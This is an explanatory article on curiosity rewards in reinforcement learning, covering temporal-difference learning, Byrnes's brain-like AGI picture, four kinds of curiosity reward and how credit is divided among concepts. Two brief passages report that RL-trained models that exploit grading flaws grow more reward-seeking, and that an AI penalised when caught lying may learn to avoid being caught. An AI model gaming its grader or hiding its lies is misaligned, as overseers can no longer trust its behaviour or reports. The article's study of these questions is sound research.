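# What an agent trained on a curiosity reward comes to value: newness, unpredictability, discovery or understanding

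## From a curiosity reward to a learned want

A curiosity reward is a number that an artificial agent receives during training, based on its own knowledge or history. The agent may receive it for reaching a situation it has rarely met, for failing to predict what it observes next, or for learning to predict better. Designers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most rewards in that field depend on events in the world, such as winning a chess game or keeping a pole upright. A curiosity reward depends on what the agent already knows, so the same event can earn a large reward early in training and none later.

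An agent trained on a reward may end up wanting something other than what the designer had in mind. A curiosity reward leaves a lot of room for this mismatch because the events that trigger it usually have several features at once. An unfamiliar thing tends to surprise the agent and, after a while, to make sense, so the agent could come to want newness, surprise or understanding. While the agent can do little more than wander, these wants are hard to tell apart because they all lead it to the same places. The difference shows once it can plan and rearrange its surroundings, because an agent that wants to be surprised would rearrange them differently from one that wants to understand them.

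### Reward and value

Suppose someone switches on a small robot in a house it has never seen. The robot is the agent and the house is its environment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto list the other parts of such a system in the introduction to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The robot has a policy, which determines what it does given what it perceives. At every step it receives a reward, which is a single number. It has a value function, which estimates the total reward it can expect from a given situation onward. It may also have a model of its environment, which it can use to predict the likely results of an action before trying it.

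A state can have low reward but high value. The hallway of the house is dull, so the robot earns almost no reward for standing in it. But every room opens off the hallway, so a robot that earns reward in the rooms will learn to value the hallway highly. The robot uses these values to choose where to go. Sutton and Barto write that we seek "states of highest value, not highest reward", because those states bring the most reward over the long run. Values are much harder to determine than rewards, because the agent receives rewards directly but has to estimate values from its own experience and keep revising them.

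The robot's world-model is its learned model of how things are and what follows from what. It is made of concepts, which are learned variables that each stand for a thing, a property or a kind of event, such as a door, darkness, stairs going down or a room not yet visited. The robot forms these concepts itself because they help it predict what its camera will show next.

How does it learn the values? The standard answer is temporal-difference learning, which has a chapter of its own, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, in the same textbook. Sutton and Barto explain the idea with a commuter who expects a thirty-minute drive home. Twenty-five minutes after leaving the office, the commuter is still bumper to bumper on the highway and reckons on another twenty-five. There is no need to reach the front door before concluding that thirty minutes was too optimistic. The commuter can start shifting the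 estimate toward fifty right there in the traffic. A temporal-difference learner does the same at every step, correcting each estimate in the light of the one that follows it. The size of the correction depends on the temporal-difference error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, s′ is the one it has arrived in, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s′) is the agent's estimate of the new situation's value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks this estimate because later reward counts for less. The sum r + γV(s′) is a better-informed estimate of the old situation's value than V(s), because one step of the future has now happened. The error is this sum minus V(s).

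For example, suppose the robot is in the hallway, which it values at 2. It opens a door and rolls into a cellar it has never entered, and the curiosity reward for that step is 1. Judging by what it can see, it values the cellar at 3. With γ at 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7. The error is positive, so the hallway was worth more than the robot had estimated. Because a single visit might have been a fluke, the robot adds only a fraction of the error to its estimate. If that fraction, called the step size, is 0.1, the hallway's value rises from 2 to 2.17.

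A week later the cellar is familiar, so entering it earns no reward, and the robot's estimate of the cellar's value has fallen to 1. If the hallway's value is still 2.17, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 2.17 = −1.27, and the hallway's value drops to about 2.04. More unrewarded visits will lower it further.

So the value that a curiosity reward gives to a particular place fades as the place becomes familiar. Value attached to something more general can last. If the robot has come to value unopened doors in general, the next one will probably be rewarding too, so the value persists. To learn this kind of value, the agent needs more than a table with one number per room. If it computes value from its concepts, one good experience in a cellar will also change how much it values attics and garden sheds, depending on which concepts gained value from the experience. The process that determines which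 concepts gain value is called credit assignment.

### A hard-coded part and a learned part

A house robot has few concepts. A more capable agent might have thousands, including ones as abstract as debt and popularity, and it would judge long plans instead of single steps. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has described how reward and value might work in such an agent, taking the brain as the model. The picture appears in *Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), the third part of the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.)

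Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem learns from scratch, meaning its output is useless early in life and becomes useful through experience. It makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. The Steering Subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and the brainstem, holds what the genome has fixed in advance, such as reflexes, hunger and the reaction to a steep drop. It also issues the rewards from which the Learning Subsystem learns. In a brain-like AI, Byrnes expects programmers to write the steering part by hand, including the reward function, and training to fill in the rest.

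The part that issues the rewards has no access to the learned concepts, because it has to be specified before they are learned. A mouse runs from a dark shape that expands overhead, which often means a swooping bird. Evolution could wire in this reaction only by giving the brainstem a crude visual system of its own. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise expanding dark shapes, but evolution could not have used it, because nobody can tell beforehand which neurons will store the pattern. A programmer is in the same position. Before training, no variable in the network stands for "understanding the house", so the programmer cannot write a reward that refers to it. The programmer can write code that counts visits to a place or measures how far a prediction missed, because neither requires a concept such as "cellar".

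In Byrnes's picture, the value function connects the number to the concepts. It takes the concepts active in the agent's current thought and estimates how good the thought is. Byrnes gives the example of eating a delicious slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. Hard-wired circuitry, which has no concept of prinsesstårta, responds to the sweet taste by issuing a reward. The concept of eating prinsesstårta is in the cortex, and because it is active at that moment, it gains value. From then on, the idea of the cake is attractive, and so is a plan to get some, even before Byrnes tastes any.

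Plans work the same way because a plan is also a thought. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to the café instead, keeps whichever idea is more appealing, and starts to act on it. In this sense, an agent wants something when its value function rates plans more highly for including it.

### Why the agent need not pursue the reward

Reward shapes the standard by which an agent trained by reinforcement learning judges plans, but the agent can apply that standard without thinking about reward. In Byrnes's picture, when the agent considers a plan, the value function rates it by the concepts in it, using the values those concepts have at that moment. The reward for carrying out the plan comes later, if at all, and adjusts those values for next time. Sutton and Barto come close to saying that the agent wants reward when they call maximizing total reward over the long run its "sole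 objective". That phrase works as a statement of the problem the designer poses, but it can mislead as a description of what goes on inside the trained agent.

Knowing that something would be rewarding is not enough to make an agent want it. People become addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is quite sure that it would produce intense feelings, yet finds the thought of taking it more or less neutral. His world-model contains the knowledge, but no experience has attached value to it.

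Alex Turner had argued along similar lines in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Turner was objecting to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal. If a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, training reinforces the routines that recognise trash, seek it out and put it away, and none of these routines has to represent reward. Turner was writing about algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, without planning through a world-model, so the essay does not settle the question for agents that plan.

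An agent with a rich enough world-model need not come to want reward itself, but it may, because it may form a concept of its own reward and that concept can gain value like any other. Byrnes concedes in *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth part of the series, that a value function that simply favours receiving reward is consistent with every possible history of rewards. There is also evidence that something similar happens in today's language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave models contrasting beliefs about what their grader rewards and measured how far their behaviour followed. In a model that had learned to exploit flaws in its grading, the average shift toward the grader's supposed preference was 86%, against 33% in the unmodified model. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can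 make models more reward-seeking as training goes on. Reward itself is therefore one of several things that an agent might learn to want.

*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic account in Asterisk by a scientist who had earlier proposed something similar, calls Byrnes's theory of the brain "far from validated in its details". It cites some support, including a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would expect them if evolution had put its species-specific instructions there. It also points out that developers do not train large language models this way, and that if such models turn out to be sufficient, the theory may have little to contribute to AI safety. The argument about wants does not depend on the anatomy, though, because it requires only an agent that forms its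 own concepts, attaches value to them based on past reward, and chooses plans by that value. An engineer could build such an agent without knowing how the brain is laid out.

### Why a designer would reward curiosity

An agent rewarded only for its task may never come across the reward. This is a reason to add a curiosity reward, despite the risk that the agent will end up wanting something other than what the designer intended. Sutton and Barto describe a general dilemma in which an agent should repeat what has worked to collect reward, but has to try new things to find out what works. If our robot earns reward only for reaching its charger, and the charger is behind three closed doors, it may bump around the hallway until its battery runs out. A reward for opening doors it hasn't opened before gives it something to learn from in the meantime.

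Byrnes makes the stronger claim that an AGI probably couldn't get started without a curiosity reward. An AI that already knows a good deal about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell doesn't need an innate curiosity drive. It will look for new information, and even for surprises, because it has learned that inventors who do so tend to get further. An AI at the start of training doesn't know that information is useful, what a solar cell is, or that it itself exists. Nothing it knows could give it a reason to explore, so the hard-coded part has to make it explore.

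This argument is about how an agent starts learning, so it applies only to the early stages, and Byrnes thinks designers could probably switch the reward off later. The argument also rests on plausibility. Byrnes points out that machine learning researchers eventually got agents to win the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and that humans seem to have such a drive, but curiosity still has a question mark in the list of ingredients that general intelligence may need. Curiosity also wouldn't be enough by itself. Byrnes suggests that an AI driven only by curiosity might keep finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology altogether. Human infants seem to also have brainstem machinery that directs their attention to faces and speech.

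The solar-cell case separates two ways of wanting information. An agent can want it as a means, because it expects the information to help with something else, or as an end, so that finding out is worth something to it even if nothing further comes of it. The two can look identical from outside for a long time. A robot looking for its charger and a robot that likes to know what is in the house will both open the cellar door. If the charger is in the cellar, the first robot plugs itself in and stops searching, while the second goes on to look in the attic.

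An agent does not need a curiosity reward to seek information. In Byrnes's account of the alignment problem, an AI with almost any long-range aim, such as curing cancer, would have reason to adopt increasing its own knowledge as a sub-goal. So an agent's habit of investigating things is weak evidence that it values information as an end. Better evidence comes from cases where the information is useless for everything else the agent wants, or where getting it would set back those other goals more than it could help them. An agent that seeks information only as a means has a reason to stop there, while one that values it as an end may continue and may give up other things to do so.

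Suppose the designer has added the curiosity reward and the agent has begun to want something for its own sake. It is not obvious what the agent wants. When the robot first rolls into the cellar, the room is unfamiliar, and a boiler roars, which the robot did not predict. The robot learns from the pipes along the ceiling where the kitchen pipes lead, so its model of the house improves. It has also opened a door, and it is in a cellar. The curiosity reward is a single number, which doesn't indicate which of these facts produced it.

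Many value functions can fit the same history of rewards but disagree about situations the agent has not met, which Byrnes calls ambiguity in the reward signal. For example, an AI that has lost reward each time someone caught it lying may have learned to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. Credit can also go only to concepts the agent already has. A beginner has hardly any, so it may lack the concept that would best fit the reward when the first rewards come in. A curiosity reward therefore leaves open what the agent learns to want.

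## Four rewards that are all called curiosity

Designers use the name "curiosity reward" for several different calculations, which can give very different rewards for the same event. *InDRiVE* (2025), a method that lets a driving agent explore before it has any task, compares three of them in a single agent, with the same data and amount of training for each. The main types reward newness, surprise, information gain and learning progress, and they are easiest to tell apart on simple cases.

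Imagine that the house robot keeps returning to four things. The first is a blank white wall in the hallway, which it has passed 10,000 times. The second is a screen in the study that shows a new toss of eight fair coins every second. The third is a meter in the cellar that counts up by one every second and never repeats a number, and the robot knows this rule. The fourth is a puzzle box in the attic with a lever and eight flaps. Pulling the lever opens some of the flaps, and which ones open depends on the time of day, by a rule the robot hasn't worked out yet.

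On each visit, the robot takes a picture when it arrives, then predicts what it will see next. The newness reward depends on that picture, while the other three rewards depend on the robot's predictions.

### Newness

The simplest way to reward newness is to count visits:

r = 1/√n(s)

Here r is the reward, s is the situation the agent is in, and n(s) is the number of times it has been there, including this one. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The wall now earns 1/√10,000, or 0.01. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) gives the statistical reason for the square root. An agent's uncertainty about a situation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the reward is proportional to how uncertain the agent should still be.

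The puzzle box looks the same on every arrival, so its newness reward falls from 1 to 0.32 over ten visits. The eight coins can form 256 patterns. By the 10,000th visit the robot has seen each one about 39 times, and the reward is down to roughly 0.16. The meter never repeats a number, so n is always 1 and the robot earns the full reward, even though it could have predicted the number. A screen with a hundred coins would also earn it the full reward on practically every visit, because the patterns would almost never repeat.

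These figures depend on what counts as the same situation. Camera pictures hardly ever repeat exactly, so an agent that counted identical pictures would find everything new. Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with a pseudo-count, which they calculate from a model of how probable each picture is:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

The model assigns the picture a probability ρ before the agent sees it and ρ′ afterwards. If one viewing raises the probability from 1/10 to 2/11, the pseudo-count N is 1, as if the agent had seen the picture once in ten earlier views. Bellemare and colleagues tried this on the Atari game Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose with later ones, even though the cars were in different positions each time.

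Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure newness with two neural networks instead. One has random parameters that never change. The other trains on the pictures the agent has seen and learns to copy the first one's output. The reward is the error in the copy:

r = ‖g(s) − f(s)‖²

Here f(s) is the list of numbers the fixed network produces for the picture s, g(s) is the trained network's attempt at the same list, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance between the two. The attempt is close for pictures like those in training and poor for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training g on handwritten digits, using a mixture of zeros and one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new examples of it.

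This reward is a prediction error, but it measures newness, because the network predicts a fixed function of the current picture, not what happens next. The reward for watching the meter would probably differ from that of an exact count, because one row of digits looks much like another and the error should shrink as the display becomes familiar.

### Surprise

A reward for surprise compares the agent's prediction with what it then observes. If the world-model predicts a single outcome, the usual measure is the squared error:

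r = ‖m(s, a) − s′‖²

Here a is the agent's action, m(s, a) is what the model predicts will follow from taking it in situation s, and s′ is what does follow. If the model gives a probability to each possible outcome, the measure is

r = −log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The result is in bits. An outcome that the model considered certain earns 0 bits, one with an even chance earns 1, and one with a chance of 1 in 256 earns 8.

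The robot therefore earns 0 bits from the wall and the meter. It earns 8 bits from the coins on every visit. It also earns 8 bits from the box at first, because it considers all 256 patterns of flaps equally likely. Suppose that as the robot works out the rule over ten visits, its surprise is 8, 8, 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0 bits.

The meter is new without being surprising. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, separate newness from surprise with a simpler example. In the repeating sequence AAABAAAB, B is rarer than A, so it is always newer. After 400 letters, the count reward is 0.1 for B and 0.06 for A. But anyone who has spotted the pattern expects each letter when it comes, so neither is a surprise. If the letters instead come at random, with B a quarter of the time, each B carries 2 bits of surprise and each A about 0.4.

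### Information gain

Surprise measures how badly a prediction missed. Information gain measures how much the agent changes its beliefs as a result. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, define it as

r = D[ p(θ | h, a, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) ]

θ is one candidate account of how the world works, and h is everything the agent has observed so far. The agent gives the account probability p(θ | h) before acting, and p(θ | h, a, s′) after taking action a and seeing the outcome s′. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the logarithm of each account's new probability divided by its old one. If the agent's beliefs don't change, D is 0.

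Suppose the robot doesn't know that one of the coins is fair, and considers every bias, from always tails to always heads, equally likely. The first toss lands heads, which carries 1 bit of surprise. It also gives 0.28 bits of information gain, because the robot now thinks the coin is less likely to favour tails. After fifty heads and fifty tails, the next toss still carries 1 bit of surprise but gives only 0.007 bits of information gain. For the whole screen of eight coins, information gain falls from 2.2 bits on the first visit to below 0.001 bits by the 10,000th.

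But if the robot is certain that some exact rule governs the box's flaps, everything it sees there rules out candidate rules, and its information gain equals its surprise. The first 8 bits eliminate 255 of every 256 candidates. Over ten visits it gains 35 bits, enough to pick out one rule from about 34 billion.

Large neural networks have too many possible settings for an exact calculation, so designers approximate it. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five models on different random samples of the agent's experience and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ:

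r = average over k of ‖mₖ(s, a) − m̄(s, a)‖²

Here mₖ is the prediction of model k, and m̄ is the average of the five predictions. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, five barely trained models might predict 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the next toss, which gives a disagreement of 0.068. After thousands of tosses, all five predict 0.5 and the disagreement is zero, but each model's squared error stays at 0.25. The formula doesn't contain s′, so the robot can calculate this reward before it acts.

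Bellemare and colleagues call counting and information gain "two sides of the same coin", but their proof links the two only in part. They prove that information gain is at most 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count, so an agent has little left to learn from a situation with a high pseudo-count. However, the proof concerns a model of how often each picture turns up, which ignores the order in which pictures appear. A low count also doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. The robot that knows the meter's rule learns nothing about how the meter works from the next number, but still gets the full reward if the count is exact.

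### Learning progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, began by rewarding prediction error. A year later he was rewarding improvement in the predictor, because error alone would draw an agent to noise. In the notation of Bellemare and colleagues, this reward is

r = eₙ(A) − eₙ₊₁(A)

where eₙ(A) is the agent's error in predicting an event A, and eₙ₊₁(A) is its error on the same event after one more piece of experience.

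For the box, the reward is the drop in surprise from each visit to the next: 0, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. It peaks between the third and fourth visits, when surprise is already falling. The drops add up to 8 bits however long the robot takes to learn, because the total is the surprise on the first visit minus the surprise on the last. A reward for surprise itself has no such limit, and it came to 35 bits here. A slower learner would have collected more of it from the same box.

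Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, measures progress by how much better the agent can compress its past:

r = C(old, h) − C(new, h)

Here h is the agent's whole history, and C is the number of bits it takes to describe h using the old or the new model. Suppose the robot has logged whether the boiler was on or off in each of 1,000 minutes, which takes 1,000 bits. It then notices that the boiler fires every fourth minute. If stating this rule takes 60 bits and the rule accounts for the entire log, the robot saves 940 bits and receives a reward of 940.

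Both models have to describe the same data. Otherwise the robot could earn a reward by turning from the coins to the blank wall, simply because the wall is easier to predict. The length of the model matters too. After a coin lands heads once, a robot that had been unsure of the coin's bias might raise the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. The toss it has already seen now takes 0.58 bits to encode instead of 1, but the robot is no better at predicting the next one. If C includes the length of the model, a change that only fits noise should not reduce C.

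Learning progress and information gain are closely related. Houthooft and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, compression progress is the same divergence as information gain with the old and new beliefs swapped, and they noticed no significant difference between the two in their experiments. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) concludes that the notions overlap a good deal but none contains the others. Learning progress and information gain differ on the robot's first visit to the box. The robot gains 8 bits of information by ruling out most of the candidate rules, but its predictions are no better on the second visit, so it has made no progress as the first formula defines it.

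### The four situations side by side

| Situation | Newness, 1/√n | Surprise, bits | Information gain, bits | Learning progress, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall, 10,000th visit | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight fair coins, 1st to 10,000th visit | 1, falling to about 0.16 | 8 every time | 2.2, falling to almost 0 | 0 |
| Meter with a known rule, every visit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle box, 1st to 10th visit | 1, falling to 0.32 | 8, falling to 0; 35 in total | 8, falling to 0; 35 in total | at most 3 at a time; 8 in total |

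The meter shows the difference between newness and surprise, and the coins show the difference between surprise and progress. On the first visit, though, the robot gets the same newness and surprise rewards from the coins as from the box. Their information gain differs only because the robot started with different assumptions about them. A robot that didn't know which of the two followed a rule would have to keep watching to find out.

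### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The coins and the box differ in whether learning can remove the surprise. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard terms for this difference. Epistemic (reducible) uncertainty is the part of a model's error that more experience can reduce. Aleatoric (irreducible) uncertainty comes from processes that are unpredictable in themselves, so no amount of experience reduces it.

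For an agent that keeps track of its beliefs, expected surprise is the sum of the information it expects to gain and the surprise it attributes to chance. Before the first toss of a coin whose bias it doesn't know, the robot expects 1 bit of surprise, of which 0.28 bits are information and 0.72 are chance. After a hundred tosses, half of them heads, it still expects 1 bit, but now only 0.007 bits are information and 0.993 are chance.

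Mavor-Parker and colleagues split squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is irreducible, bias remains because the model's form doesn't suit the problem, and variance comes from having seen too little data. They argue that a curious agent should look for variance, but a simpler agent observes only the sum of all three, which can be large when the variance is small. Burda and colleagues add that error can also arise because training fails to find the best model available.

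What an agent can learn also depends on the agent. Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys' motion need not be random, but it is so hard to predict that an arm rewarded for its prediction errors could go on shaking them indefinitely. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π. A short program can compute every digit, but a simple statistical learner can only guess the next one. A learner that cannot find the program makes no progress on the digits, just as if they were random.

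### When the rewards fade

Once the robot has mastered the box, the rewards for surprise, information gain and learning progress all reach zero. The newness reward fades more slowly: it is still 0.32 on the tenth visit, although the robot has nothing left to work out, and falls to 0.1 only on the hundredth. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, regards the fading of newness and prediction-error rewards as a practical defect, because an agent may stop exploring when they run out. A designer may intend this fading, however, so that the agent moves on from things it has understood.

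The exceptions are things that never run out of newness or randomness. The meter gives a newness reward indefinitely if the robot counts each exact reading separately, and the coins always give a surprise reward. A noisy TV can give both indefinitely, because its pictures are irreducibly random and practically never repeat. Rewards for information gain and learning progress still fade there, at least when the agent can measure them accurately. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) relies on this to keep agents from getting stuck, but describes the general problem as still open.

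*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) works out where each reward ends up in a small world that an agent can explore fully. Average surprise settles at the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their randomness, which is 8 bits for the coins and 0 for the box. Information gain goes to zero everywhere. The paper measures newness as −log of the fraction of time the agent has spent in a place. This reward need not fade overall. An agent that divides its time equally among a hundred rooms earns log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, at every step. A room's newness rises while the agent is elsewhere, so the agent keeps revisiting all the rooms.

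### From formula to value

Gruaz and colleagues also ran simulated agents through worlds where one room had random transitions and the other rooms did not. In one test, an agent wandered at random while the researchers recorded the reward each formula would have given it. During learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87. In another test, the agents pursued the rewards. Those seeking surprise eventually spent much of their time in the random room, while those seeking information gain explored widely, then drifted toward acting at random as less remained to learn.

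Those agents planned with the reward formula itself, so the formula determined what they sought. An agent with a learned value function receives only the numbers the formula produces. Rewards for information gain and rewards for surprise have a correlation of 0.87, so a history of one looks much like a history of the other. The reward also coincides with other events. When Burda and colleagues plotted their newness reward over one game of Montezuma's Revenge, many of the spikes came as the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object.

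With compression progress, the reward may arrive after the event that earned it. In Schmidhuber's design, the compressor works through old data in the background, possibly while the agent sleeps, so the reward for a morning in the attic could come when the robot is back in the hallway. He notes that this makes it harder for the agent to learn which of its actions led to the reward. So the formula determines when the agent earns a reward and how large it is, but not, by itself, what the agent comes to value.

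## How credit is divided among concepts that occur together

When the robot first rolls into the cellar and the boiler roars, the credit for the reward could go to the subject matter (cellars, boilers and pipes), to unfamiliarity, to surprise or to coming to understand the house. It might also go to a concept of the state the robot is in at such moments, which in a person would be the feeling of interest, or to the reward itself, if the robot's world-model includes the fact that it receives rewards.

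If a robot credits boilers for its reward, it will look for more boilers, but if it credits the feeling of interest, it will look for whatever holds its attention, which might be a puzzle or a slot machine.

Animals face the same problem when food or pain follows several things at once, and psychologists since Pavlov have run experiments on how animals solve it. In these experiments, a cue is anything that might signal the food or pain. An agent's concepts can act as cues, so the experiments are a useful guide to how credit might be divided among them.

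### What decides which concept gains value

In Byrnes's picture of the brain, credit goes to whatever concepts are active when the reward arrives. This process is mechanical, and it can go wrong if the agent misreads the situation. In an example from *The technical alignment problem*, Tessa punches someone in the stomach. The victim mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and is nervous around Jessa afterwards. Similarly, a robot that thought the roar came from the washing machine could come to value washing machines.

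Which concept gets more credit therefore depends on when the reward arrives. A reward for surprise arrives with the roar, when the robot has noticed something unexpected but understands nothing about it yet. A reward for learning progress arrives later, when the robot's predictions have improved and it is thinking about how the pipes connect. So the first reward gives more credit to the concept of surprise and the second to the concept of understanding, even if every visit includes both.

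Temporal-difference learning passes value back to whatever usually comes before a reward. Puzzlement comes before most insights, so even a robot rewarded for progress will learn to value being puzzled. If half of its puzzles end in an insight worth 1, puzzlement will be worth about 0.5, minus a small discount for the delay. The value function can store the same number whether the robot wants puzzlement for its own sake or for the insight that may follow.

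Longer delays are harder to handle. If the reward from Schmidhuber's compressor arrives after the robot has gone back to the hallway, the hallway could get the credit. Animals can solve a similar problem. Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, let mice drink grape Kool-Aid and made them ill half an hour later. Neurons in the amygdala that had responded to the new flavour became less active when the mice stopped drinking, then became active again when the sickness signal arrived. The brain had in effect recalled the flavour in time to link it to the illness. An artificial agent would need some similar way to recall what a late reward was for.

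Learners can also have built-in biases about which cues go with which outcomes. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, describes a classic experiment by Garcia and Koelling. Thirsty rats drank salty water from a tube, setting off a light and a sound each time they touched it. X-rays or a poisonous salt made some of the rats ill, and others got an electric shock. The experimenters then tested the taste separately from the light and sound. The rats that had been ill drank less when the water tasted salty, but the light and sound didn't put them off. The shocked rats showed the opposite pattern. Both groups had met all the cues together, so the rats must have been more inclined to link taste with illness, and sights and sounds with pain. An engineer could build in a similar bias by letting the value function read only some of the agent's concepts.

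The mice had a bias too. After a single bout of illness, those that had never tasted grape before avoided it, while those that had drunk it on four earlier days still preferred it to water. An unfamiliar thing may therefore get more credit than a familiar one. But the mice learned to avoid grape, and the experiment doesn't show that they learned anything about unfamiliar flavours in general.

Some cues are also more salient, or easier to notice or learn about, and they can reduce learning about other cues that occur with them. Psychologists call this overshadowing. Leon Kamin showed it with rats that pressed a lever for food, as Seraganian (2022) recounts in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*. The rats learned to fear a quiet noise when a shock followed it. When Kamin presented the same noise together with a more salient light before the shock, the rats learned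 almost nothing about the noise.

The order in which cues are introduced also matters. Kamin gave one group of rats 16 trials in which a louder noise came before a shock, then eight trials in which the noise and a light came before it together. Another group had only the eight trials with both cues. He then turned on the light alone and measured how far the rats slowed their lever pressing, on a scale where 0.5 means no fear and 0 means they stopped completely. The rats trained only with both cues scored about 0.05. Those trained with the noise first scored 0.45, so they had learned almost nothing about the light. In this effect, called blocking, a cue that already predicts the outcome keeps cues added later from gaining much credit.

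Maes and colleagues later failed to find blocking in 15 experiments, which led to a dispute about how robust it is. Seraganian argues that the experiments had flaws that could have hidden the effect. In two of them, even the control animals showed no fear of the test cue, so those experiments could not have shown blocking. Researchers have also found blocking in several species and with many kinds of training, so it seems to be a real tendency that depends on the conditions.

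Finally, if the robot has no concept of coming to understand something, the credit for a progress reward must go to concepts it does have, no matter how well the missing one would have fitted.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put several of these effects into one formula in the 1970s. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes theirs as by far the most influential of the models from that period in which prediction errors drive learning. After each episode, the value of every concept that was active changes by

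ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the value of concept i, and αᵢ is its salience. λ is the reward for the episode, and β sets how fast the agent learns from it. ΣV is the sum of the values of all the active concepts, which is the reward the agent expected. The term in brackets is therefore a prediction error, the same as the temporal-difference error except that it leaves out the value of what comes next.

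All the active concepts share this error, as *How common is a common error term?* emphasises, which is why the rule produces blocking. Once the noise predicts the whole shock, λ − ΣV is zero, so the light gains no value. The rule also assumes that values add up, and some evidence from animals supports this. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, cites an experiment in which Rescorla trained animals on two cues separately, then presented the cues together with the same reward. Afterwards, the animals responded less to each cue. If they had added the two values, they would have expected more reward than they got, and the negative error would have lowered both values.

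### Why value moves from rooms to newness

A particular room loses its value as it becomes familiar, while a more general concept can keep its value. The Rescorla–Wagner rule shows how this can happen. Suppose "cellar" and "new place" both have a salience of 0.5, and β is 0.5. The first visit to the cellar earns a reward of 1, and both concepts rise from 0 to 0.25. Later visits earn nothing. "New place" is no longer active on those visits, so it stays at 0.25 while "cellar" falls back toward 0.

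When the robot enters the attic, it expects a reward of 0.25 and receives 1. The error of 0.75 raises the value of "new place" to 0.44. "Attic" gains a little value too, then loses it once the attic is familiar. After ten rooms, "new place" is worth 0.94 and the familiar rooms are worth almost nothing.

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) found a related problem in agents rewarded according to visit counts. When an agent can't see the counts, the reward for the same square of a maze keeps changing for no visible reason. The researchers therefore showed the agent the counts. This gives the reward a fixed relationship to what the agent can observe, so a square with a low count always earns a high reward. Agents that saw the counts generally explored more of the maze than agents trained on the same reward without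 them. This was true even of agents with a memory, which could in principle have learned to keep count themselves.

The researchers then gave trained agents false counts that marked every square except one as visited. The agents headed straight for that square, so they had evidently learned to seek whatever was marked as unvisited, wherever it was. Because the researchers supplied the counts, the result shows that an agent can use a concept of newness, but not that it would form one unaided. The results from the agents with a memory suggest that forming one may be hard.

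The drift also has exceptions. A subject that keeps producing reward can keep its value, as the screen of coin tosses would under a surprise reward. Mathematics might also keep its value for an agent rewarded for learning progress, if the agent kept finding new things to learn. A room such as the cellar loses its value only if the robot goes back and no longer gets a reward there. If training ends before then, the robot may go on wanting to see it.

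### A worked example with noise

Newness may have to share credit with surprise and understanding, as well as with particular rooms. Suppose the robot's training consists entirely of discoveries, in which something new surprises it and then starts to make sense. Each discovery earns a total reward of 1. Surprise has a salience of 0.5, newness 0.3 and understanding 0.2. These numbers are invented, based on a guess that a sudden shock is easier to notice than a gradual improvement in understanding.

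With β at 0.5, the first discovery raises the three values to 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. The robot now predicts a reward of 0.5, so the next error is half as large and raises each value by half as much. The values approach 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to the full reward. After seven discoveries, the robot predicts the reward to within 1%.

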